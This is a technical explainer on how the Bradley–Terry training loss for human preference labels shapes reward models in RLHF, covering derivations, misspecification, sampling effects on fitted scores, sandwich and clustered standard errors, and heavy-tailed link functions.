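# How the training loss for human preference data shapes what reward models learn

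## Preference data, reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train reward models on human judgments because nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "tactful", but most people can pick the better of two answers. This training is one step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard form of RLHF, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses that people wrote, collect human judgments of the model's own outputs, and fit a reward model to those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

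The judgments are labels such as "A is better than B", and the reward model has to learn scores from them. The training loss connects the scores to the labels, using an assumption about how people choose their labels. That assumption is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a fixed S-shaped function of the difference between their scores.

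### From a language model to a score

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and its last layer uses that list to predict the next word or word fragment. In the usual method, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer that maps the hidden state at the end of the response to a single number. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, the score is a weighted sum of its entries, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The hidden state of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 entries, according to a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training usually adjusts the weights $\eta$ and the network underneath them together.

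Developers can use the finished reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses, but its main use is as the target of reinforcement learning. There the language model $\pi$ changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the language model from wandering off to odd responses that happen to score well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is true for picking the best candidate. The objective above trades reward against distance from the starting model, however, so there the sizes of the differences matter too.

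### What annotators record

The table gives invented labels in each common format for a pair of responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B is "That depends on the egg and on how you like it."

| Format | What the annotator answers | Example label |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which is better, A or B? | A |
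| Choice with a tie option | A, B, or equally good? | Tie |
| Graded comparison | Much better, better or equal, in five steps from A to B | A better (step 2 of 5) |
| Separate ratings | How good is each response, from 1 to 5? | A: 4, B: 3 |
| Repeated labels | The forced choice, put to 100 people | A: 73, B: 27 |

All of these are in use. The preference-data chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, as an example of the tie option. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step comparison, which has no midpoint for a tie. Some applications collect only a thumbs up or down on a single response. Whatever the format, developers have mostly reduced the label to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, discarding the step the rater chose on the scale. Outsiders can rarely check how much information this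 loses. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### From a likelihood to a loss

A forced choice is not a score, so a network cannot simply learn to copy it. The bridge is a likelihood: the probability that an assumed model of human judgment gives to the recorded labels. Suppose each of the 100 annotators above prefers A with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of their particular sequence of answers is then $p^{73}(1-p)^{27}$, and maximum likelihood chooses the $p$ that makes this largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. Flipping the sign gives something to minimise, and dividing by 100 gives the average loss per label:

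$$-0.73\log p-0.27\log(1-p).$$

With natural logarithms, as everywhere below, this loss is 0.693 at $p=0.5$, 0.583 at $p=0.73$ and 0.699 at $p=0.9$. It is lowest at $p=0.73$, the observed share.

The logarithm affects what the model learns. As Lambert points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is a different problem from maximising the average log-probability. In the egg example, the average probability is $0.73p+0.27(1-p)$, which keeps rising until $p=1$. Training on it would push the model towards certainty that everyone prefers A, even though 27 people did not.

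A reward model assigns a score to each response in a pair. The link function converts the reward gap, the score of one response minus the score of the other, into the probability $p$, so the model cannot fit $p$ independently for each pair.

### Random utility and the logistic curve

One way to arrive at a link function is to suppose that each response has a fixed value, and that an annotator acts on that value plus some random noise. Economists call this random utility. For the two responses,

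$$U_A=r_A+\varepsilon_A,\qquad U_B=r_B+\varepsilon_B,$$

and the annotator picks A when $U_A>U_B$. Everything now depends on the distribution of the noise. Bradley–Terry follows if both noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$.

The derivation is short. Suppose $U_A$ comes out at $u$. Then A wins if $U_B$ falls below $u$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(u-r_B)})$. Averaging over all values of $u$, weighted by the density of $U_A$, gives

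$$P(A\succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-(u-r_A)}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_A)}\big)\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_B)}\big)\,du.$$

Substituting $t=e^{-u}$ makes the integral elementary:

$$P(A\succ B)=\int_0^{\infty}e^{r_A}\,e^{-t(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives probability 0.5 and a gap of 1 gives 0.73, so the 100 egg annotators behaved almost exactly as a reward gap of 1 predicts.

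*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes a 1967 rationale for assuming Gumbel noise. If the strongest of many small stimuli determines a person's impression, the noise is typically Gumbel, whereas if the impression is the average of those stimuli, the noise is Gaussian and the resulting curve is slightly different. It is hard to tell which account fits a person reading two chatbot answers, but the Bradley–Terry formula does not depend on this account of the noise. The paper collects many other derivations, including one based on a race between two teams that score at random times, where the first to score wins. A good fit to the Bradley–Terry curve is therefore not evidence that people's judgments contain Gumbel noise.

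Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C.

The noise can also be interpreted in more than one way. Sun and colleagues treat each annotator as perfectly consistent but personally biased, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) similarly separates a public utility that everyone shares from a private one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives every annotator a separate utility function and adds Gumbel noise. A single label per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases, because a 73% preference for one response can come from one person who wavers or from a population that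 disagrees.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the value-plus-noise model, with Gaussian noise, in 1927. Ernst Zermelo applied what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula to chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to language models, with annotators picking the best of four texts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the loss treated every pair in a ranking as a comparison. *Direct Preference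 Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on the preference pairs, but kept the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### The loss and its gradient

Write $\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison, and its slope, are

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log(1+e^{-\Delta}),\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

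When the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the model gives the recorded label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. The loss is then $-\log 0.73=0.31$, and its gradient with respect to the score gap has size $1-0.73=0.27$. This size always equals the probability the model gives to the opposite label. Gradient descent widens the gap by raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's.

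| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the annotator by a wide margin hardly affect training. When the model ranks a pair the opposite way by a wide margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude close to 1, whether the mistake is the model's or the annotator's.

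With repeated labels, these pushes balance out. At a gap of 1 between the egg responses, 73 labels widen the gap with a push of 0.27 each, 19.6 in total, and 27 labels narrow it with a push of 0.73 each, 19.7 in total. The totals are equal at a gap of 0.995, where the predicted probability is 73%.

When a pair has only one label, there is no opposing label to offset it, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and no finite gap is best. Sun and colleagues note that preference data sets typically compare each response only once. On Arena, by contrast, 130 chatbots shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model gives similar scores to responses with similar hidden states, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of many others, which can limit how far the scores spread. If the hidden states stay fixed and only the final weights $\eta$ change, the fit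 is an ordinary logistic regression on differences of hidden states, as Liu and colleagues show.

The check is imperfect, and reward models can overfit quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a single pass over the shuffled pairs caused overfitting, because pairs from the same ranking are so closely related. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. Lambert writes that the most common practice now is to go through the data only once.

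### What comparisons can fix

Adding 10 to the scores of both egg responses leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The shift can differ between prompts, so same-prompt comparisons determine only the score differences between responses to each prompt. A score of 3 for an egg answer and 1 for a poem therefore does not mean that people think more highly of the egg answer. Any difference in overall score level between prompts comes from the network's starting point and how it generalises.

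Developers therefore have to choose a zero themselves. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by a single constant so that responses written by its annotators averaged 0, but this leaves the levels of individual prompts arbitrary. That is harmless in principle for the reinforcement learning objective, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which responses the model should move towards. It is a problem for someone who filters a data set by discarding everything that scores below 0. Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which would provide some of the missing information about how the levels of those prompts relate.

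The noise sets the unit of the scores. If the Gumbel noise has scale $\tau$ instead of 1, the probability becomes $\sigma((u_A-u_B)/\tau)$, where $u$ is the underlying value, and the fitted reward is $u/\tau$. A difference in value of 3 with noise of scale 3 produces the same 73% preference probability as a difference of 1 with noise of scale 1. A large reward gap may therefore mean that one response is much better, or only that the difference was easy to see. The difference between two standard Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a reward gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation.

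Real labels give roughly similar figures. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, two annotators would agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. That equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6. This is only a rough guide because pairs vary a great deal in difficulty.

### The assumptions in the loss

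Minimising the loss produces scores whether or not the assumptions behind it hold. The first assumption is that all annotators share one reward, so disagreement between them counts as noise, not as a difference in taste. The noise is assumed to have the same spread for every prompt, pair and person, so a hurried judgement of a long essay counts as much as a careful judgement of a simple answer. There are no ties in the model, because two continuous noisy values have zero probability of being equal. The difference in noise is assumed to be logistic, which determines how quickly the probability of preferring the lower-scored response falls as the score gap grows. Finally, labels are assumed to be independent given the scores, so 100 labels from one person carry as much weight as one label each from 100 people.

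*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list of assumptions and adds that they often fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues were already adjusting for such failures in 2017. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side, dropped pairs the annotator could not compare, and assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random.

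## What a fitted reward means when the likelihood is wrong

When people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their preferences. The model is then misspecified, but training still settles on particular scores. Huber (1967) gave broad conditions under which a maximum likelihood estimate converges to a definite limit even when the model is wrong. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, interpreted that limit as the member of the model family closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, and showed how to draw inferences about it.

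### The closest reward in the family

Take one pair of responses, and suppose that annotators prefer the first with probability $p$ while the reward model predicts $q$. The expected loss per label splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. The term $H(p)$ does not depend on the scores. It is the loss that remains even for a model that knows $p$ exactly, because individual labels are random. The KL term is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so it is the only part that training can reduce.

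A data set contains many pairs. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that put response $i$ against response $j$, which is the pair-sampling distribution. With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood finds the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

These scores are the best-fitting reward, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss and describe the fit as a projection of the real preference probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family.

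If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, every KL term can be zero at once. The weights then affect only how quickly the estimate converges, provided that the comparisons link all the responses together. If the model is wrong, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the weights determine how much each pair's fit counts in that tradeoff.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by training small networks on synthetic comparisons among 16 items, using two sets of labels. The first set followed a Bradley–Terry model. The second was altered so that no scores could reproduce it, but it had the same best-fitting reward. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were within about 0.1 of that reward in both cases, measured by root-mean-square error. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 0.028 with the Bradley–Terry labels and 0.066 with the altered ones. With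 a quarter as much data, the error for the altered labels was only slightly higher, at 0.072.

### Fitted wins equal observed wins

The best-fitting reward satisfies a simple condition. On average, a comparison with $j$ pushes $r_i$ up by $p_{ij}-\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, the real preference probability minus the predicted one. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on each response cancel across its opponents:

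$$\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\qquad\text{for every response } i.$$

The left side is the rate at which response $i$ wins, and the right side is the rate the model predicts. The two must match for each response across all its comparisons, but not for each pair, so a response can win far more often than predicted against one opponent and far less often against another. The loss is convex in the scores, so when the comparisons link all the responses and no preference is unanimous, exactly one set of reward gaps satisfies the condition.

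### Three responses, worked in full

Suppose three responses answer the same tax question. C contains an arithmetic slip. B follows the same steps but gets the right figure, so the slip is easy to notice when the two are compared. A takes a different and better route, which makes the slip in C hard to notice. In each pair, a majority of annotators prefer the better response. They choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C only 60%. These numbers are close to an example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), which attributes such patterns to limited attention.

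With 100 labels on each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 90 = 130, and C wins 40 + 10 = 50. Setting C's score to 0, the matching conditions for A and B are

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A)=1.2,\qquad \sigma(r_B-r_A)+\sigma(r_B)=1.3.$$

The solution is $r_A=1.03$ and $r_B=1.17$, which puts B about 0.15 above A. The model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, 14 points below the true figure of 60%. Its prediction is also 14 points too low for B over C, and 14 points too high for A over C. Each response therefore has one error in its favour and an equal one against it, so its predicted win total matches the true total.

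Now change only how often annotators see each pair.

| A–B pairs, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% | 76% | 74% |
| 1.5 times as common | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 times as common | 1.22 | 0.99 | 56% | 73% | 77% |
| *Real preferences* | | | *60%* | *90%* | *60%* |

Preferences are the same in every row, but B leads by 0.15 in the first, the two tie in the second, and A leads by 0.23 in the third. We can find where the lead changes by counting wins. With $k$ times as many A–B pairs, A wins $60k+60$ comparisons and B wins $40k+90$. A and B are compared with C equally often, so whichever has the higher score also has the higher predicted total. The totals are equal, and the scores tie, at $k=1.5$.

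By the same reasoning, when all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate, called the Borda count. B should rank first by that standard, but A should rank first by head-to-head majority, and in the tax example A is the better answer. How the data is collected, rather than the loss, determines which standard applies, usually without anyone having chosen it.

The mix of responses matters as well as the mix of pairs. Suppose the language model also generates a near-copy of A, which ties with A and has the same win rates as A against B and C. If every pair is equally common, A's average win rate is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 and B's is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3. These are equal, so the near-copy removes B's lead. A near-copy of C would instead widen B's lead. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same weakness in Elo, a chess rating system that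 uses the same logistic curve, where adding clones of one player can quickly make the predictions worse.

A developer who knows the sampling rates can correct for them by giving each A–B label a weight of one quarter when those pairs are four times as common. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the target score directly from the preference probabilities, so that it doesn't depend on how often each pair was sampled. One of the paper's targets is a least-squares fit to the log-odds that weights all pairs equally, which would put B 0.33 above A on the numbers above. This makes the choice of weighting explicit, but the scores still have to fit some pair badly.

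### Why a larger network does not help

Because odds multiply along a chain under Bradley–Terry, log-odds must add:

$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}=\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

In the example, the right side is 0.41 + 2.20 = 2.60, which corresponds to a 93% preference for A over C. Annotators preferred A to C only 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. Xing shows that scores fitting every pair exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 2.20, so no scores fit all three pairs.

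The fit above let A, B and C take any scores, and a neural network scoring three responses to one prompt has no more freedom than that. With equal numbers of each pair, the loss cannot fall below 0.605 per label. A model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.557. The gap of 0.048 is the average KL divergence that remains, and neither a larger network nor more labels would reduce it.

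The failure can occur even when majority preferences are transitive. Here A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so the majorities form a consistent order. Additivity is a much stronger requirement than a consistent order, and Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo fails to recover the order even in some very simple transitive games.

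The size of the problem in practice is less clear. Xing rejects additivity in votes from Arena, but the best scalar scores there lose only about 0.003 bits per comparison, compared with 0.07 bits in the tax example. Those scores rate whole chatbots, averaged over prompts and voters, so they may be weak evidence about individual responses.

Departures are likely to be larger in some data. In Xing's account, the log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the annotator's sensitivity to that difference. A sensitivity that is the same for every pair only rescales the reward, but one that varies between pairs generally breaks additivity. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and found that the most sensitive person was six times as sensitive as the least. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot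 answers, but this is a large variation for a task with a correct answer.

More labels of the same kind would not reveal the true values either. If sensitivity can differ from pair to pair, true values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the tax data perfectly, and so do 20, 1 and 0. Telling these apart requires another kind of measurement, such as response time. In the bar experiment, response times fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close to the target, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest, but a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference.

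Pukdee and colleagues show that preferences are additive whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, given the prompt. The score that fits is then $\log\big(p_+(y\mid x)/p_-(y\mid x)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of drawing response $y$ from the "chosen" and the "rejected" source. A developer who labels a strong model's outputs as chosen and a weak model's as rejected satisfies this condition. The fitted reward then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the response, which may differ from how much people like it. Pukdee and colleagues also suspect misspecification when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Such editing doesn't prove misspecification, because preferences can still be additive when the two responses depend on each other.

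### When the reward class is too small

A different error arises when additive scores exist but the network cannot represent them. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The reward class, however, contains only scores of the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$, so raising the first response necessarily lowers the second. (They study direct preference optimization, where the language model itself limits which rewards are available.)

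Maximum likelihood again finds the closest available reward, which again depends on how often each pair is compared. With equal numbers of each pair, the best value is $\alpha\approx-0.43$. This correctly gives the second response the highest score, but it scores the first response below the third. Once comparisons between the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as those for each of the other pairs, $\alpha$ becomes positive and the second response gets the lowest score, even though it is the best.

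This looks like the tax example because the learned order again changes with the sampling, but the remedy is different. A network that can score the three responses separately recovers the scores 1, 2 and 0 under any mix of pairs, and its loss falls to the minimum that the randomness of the labels allows. That remedy would not help in the tax example, where each response could already have its own score.

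### One label per pair

So far each pair has had many labels. Most preference data sets have only a few responses per prompt, often two, and a single label for each pair. Two responses cannot form a loop of comparisons, so a single reward gap can represent any preference probability, and the conflict between A, B and C cannot appear within such a prompt. More data in this setting means more prompts, and what the model learns depends on how the network pools information across them.

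The matching condition changes accordingly. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state $\phi$, the condition for those weights is

$$\sum_k (y_k-q_k)\,\big(\phi_k^{(1)}-\phi_k^{(2)}\big)=0,$$

where $k$ runs over the comparisons, $\phi_k^{(1)}$ and $\phi_k^{(2)}$ are the hidden states of the two responses, $y_k$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, and $q_k$ is the predicted probability that it wins. Suppose one entry of $\phi$ were 1 for answers containing a bulleted list and 0 for all others. Lists would then win against plain answers exactly as often in the model's predictions as in the data, across all prompts together. The condition guarantees nothing about an individual response, or about lists in answers to medical questions. Real hidden states are rarely so tidy, and a single pass through the data meets the condition only approximately.

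A, B and C can now stand for kinds of response that recur across prompts, and the pair-sampling distribution describes how often each kind is paired with each of the others. If the network distinguishes only these three kinds, the scores in the earlier table apply unchanged.

With pooling, though, a larger network sometimes helps. Suppose A-type answers show every step of the working. People nearly always prefer them to both other kinds on 60% of prompts, say those about mathematics, and nearly always prefer the other kinds on the remaining 40%, mostly small talk. They prefer B to C 90% of the time on all prompts. Averaged over prompts, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90%, and A to C 60%, the same figures as in the tax example. Within each topic, however, additive scores fit almost perfectly, and a network that can distinguish mathematics from small talk can learn both sets of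 scores. If the 60–40 split is between annotators instead of topics, extra capacity doesn't help, because the reward model's input doesn't include who gave the label.

With pooling, the reward model also scores pairs that no annotator compared. Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity they call connectivity to measure how well the training pairs support this. Connectivity is low when two reward functions could agree on nearly all the training pairs but still disagree about the test responses. For each of four public data sets, they trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs, using frozen hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four layers on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons.

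| Training data | Connectivity to the test set (×10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused data sets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy. Connectivity alone does not correctly rank the four data sets by accuracy, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because its training pairs came from the same source as the test. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

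### The sandwich variance

All of this describes what happens with unlimited data. A finite sample adds random error around the best-fitting reward, and the usual formula for the size of that error assumes the model is correct.

The general formula takes a few lines to derive. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $\theta^*$ their best-fitting values and $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $n$ labels. For scores that are linear in the parameters, label $k$ contributes the gradient $s_k(\theta)=(y_k-q_k)\,d_k$ to the log-likelihood, where $d_k$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. At the estimate, these gradients sum to zero. Expanding that sum around $\theta^*$ gives

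$$0\approx\frac1n\sum_k s_k(\theta^*)-J\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^*\approx J^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_k s_k(\theta^*),$$

where $J=\mathbb{E}[\,q(1-q)\,dd^\top]$ is the average curvature of the loss. The gradients have mean zero at $\theta^*$, by the matching condition. If the labels are independent, the average gradient has variance $V/n$ with $V=\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2\,dd^\top]$, and therefore

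$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,J^{-1}VJ^{-1}.$$

This is called the sandwich variance because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$ (Geyer, 2003, *5601 Notes*). When the model is correct, a label's expected squared error $(y-q)^2$ equals $q(1-q)$, so $V=J$ and the formula reduces to $J^{-1}/n$, which statistical software reports by default.

When the model is wrong, the expected squared error for a pair is $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$. In the tax example with equal sampling, this is 0.259 for A against C, where $q(1-q)$ is 0.194, and 0.109 for B against C, where $q(1-q)$ is 0.180. The ordinary formula can therefore give a value that is too low or too high. The table gives standard errors for 300 labels, with the pair for each label drawn at random.

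| Reward gap | Best-fitting value | Ordinary standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| A minus C | 1.03 | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| B minus C | 1.17 | 0.186 | 0.169 |

The term $(p-q)^2$ reflects random variation in which pairs enter the sample. This variation does not matter if the model is correct, but if the model is misspecified, the fitted reward changes with the mix of pairs. *Models as Approximations II*, by Buja, Brown and colleagues, separates this source of error from the randomness of the labels for regression models in general.

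When the labels are independent, the corrections in the table are small, even though the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. The sandwich formula measures how much the estimates vary around the best-fitting reward, but it doesn't bring that reward closer to what people value. With 1,700 labels, B's 0.15 lead over A would be about two standard errors, and a larger sample would make the analyst more confident in the wrong order. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors" (2012)* points out that when a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, so the sandwich formula adds little.

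Repeated labels from the same annotator are a more serious problem for the ordinary standard error formula. Suppose 20 annotators each label 50 comparisons between an A-type and a B-type answer, 12 of them always choose A, and the other 8 always choose B. The data set contains 1,000 labels, 60% of them for A. Treating the labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But the data set in effect contains only one independent answer from each of 20 people, so the standard error is 11 points, about seven times as large. People are seldom so rigid, but even a correlation of only 0.1 between labels from the same person makes the variance $1+49\times0.1=5.9$ times the naive figure and the standard error 2.4 times.

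The correction adds up each annotator's gradients before squaring. With $S_a$ as the sum of $s_k$ over annotator $a$'s labels, the middle term of the sandwich becomes $V=\frac1n\sum_a S_aS_a^\top$. If an annotator's errors are all in the same direction, they accumulate in $S_a$ instead of cancelling. Imbens and Kolesar attribute this extension to Liang and Zeger (1986). They also recommend routinely adjusting for small samples, which matters here because the relevant sample size is the number of annotators. The calculation needs an annotator identifier for each label.

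These formulas suit leaderboards and linear scoring layers on frozen hidden states, where labels greatly outnumber parameters. A full reward model has billions of adjustable weights, and Frauen and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals can be invalid when a flexible network produces the scores. For a linear layer, a practical alternative is to draw annotators at random with replacement, refit the layer on all their labels, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the standard error without requiring $J$ or $V$.

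## Choosing the link function when judgments are heavy-tailed

In the tax example, no set of scores could reproduce the preferences. The model can also be misspecified when every response has a definite value and every pair has the same kind of noise, but the link function has the wrong shape. The tail of the curve matters most here. It gives the probability that an annotator picks a much worse response, perhaps through a slip of the mouse or a misread prompt.

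### Three links and their tails

A link function is the cumulative distribution of the noise in the gap between two responses. If the noise in each response's value is Gaussian, the noise in the gap is Gaussian too, and the link is the Gaussian cumulative curve $\Phi$, known as the probit. The Cauchy distribution is another bell curve, with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The difference between two Cauchy draws is again Cauchy, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, use this to derive the link

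$$P(A\succ B)=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac{r_A-r_B}{s}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the scale of the noise in the gap.

Each link function has its own natural scale for the reward gap, so a fair comparison has to rescale them. The three curves in the table are scaled so that each gives a 27% chance of picking the worse response when the gap is 1.

| True gap | Gaussian | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
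| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.67% | 7.1% |
| 10 | less than 1 in a billion | 0.005% | 3.6% |

For close pairs, the Gaussian and logistic links are almost the same. At a gap of 2, it would take about 4,000 labels to tell them apart. They differ from each other, and much more from the Cauchy link, in the probability they give to a judge preferring a much worse response. Doubling the gap from 5 to 10 divides that probability by about 150 under the logistic link, but only by about 2 under the Cauchy.

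### Fitting Bradley–Terry to other noise

When one pair has many labels, the Bradley–Terry fit matches the observed preference probability exactly. If the true link is $F$ and the true gap is $\Delta$, the fitted gap is therefore the log-odds

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{F(\Delta)}{1-F(\Delta)}.$$

With Cauchy noise of scale 1, a true gap of 4 produces a 92.2% preference, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.5. The next table gives the fitted gap for several true gaps, using Cauchy noise of scale 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the gap.

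| True gap | Fitted gap, Cauchy noise | Fitted gap, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 53 |

Rescaling cannot undo this distortion, because it is nonlinear. A true gap of 10 is 2.5 times a true gap of 4, but under Cauchy noise the fitted gap for the first is only 1.4 times the fitted gap for the second. Under Gaussian noise, the fit instead exaggerates large differences.

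### The pull of one contradicting label

Suppose the fitted gap $\Delta$ for a pair is 5 and a new annotator prefers the lower-scored response. The gradient of the loss for that label acts to shrink the gap and has size $f(\Delta)/(1-F(\Delta))$, where $F$ is the link and $f$ is its slope. With each link in its own unit, this size is 0.99 for the logistic, 5.2 for the probit and 0.19 for the Cauchy. Rescaling the curves as in the first table lowers the probit figure to 2.1 and hardly changes the other two.

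When a label contradicts a large reward gap $\Delta$, the size of the probit loss's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Such a label is almost impossible under Gaussian noise unless the gap is smaller, so a single mistaken label can outweigh many sensible ones. The logistic gradient levels off at 1. The Cauchy gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\Delta$, because Cauchy noise produces occasional large errors.

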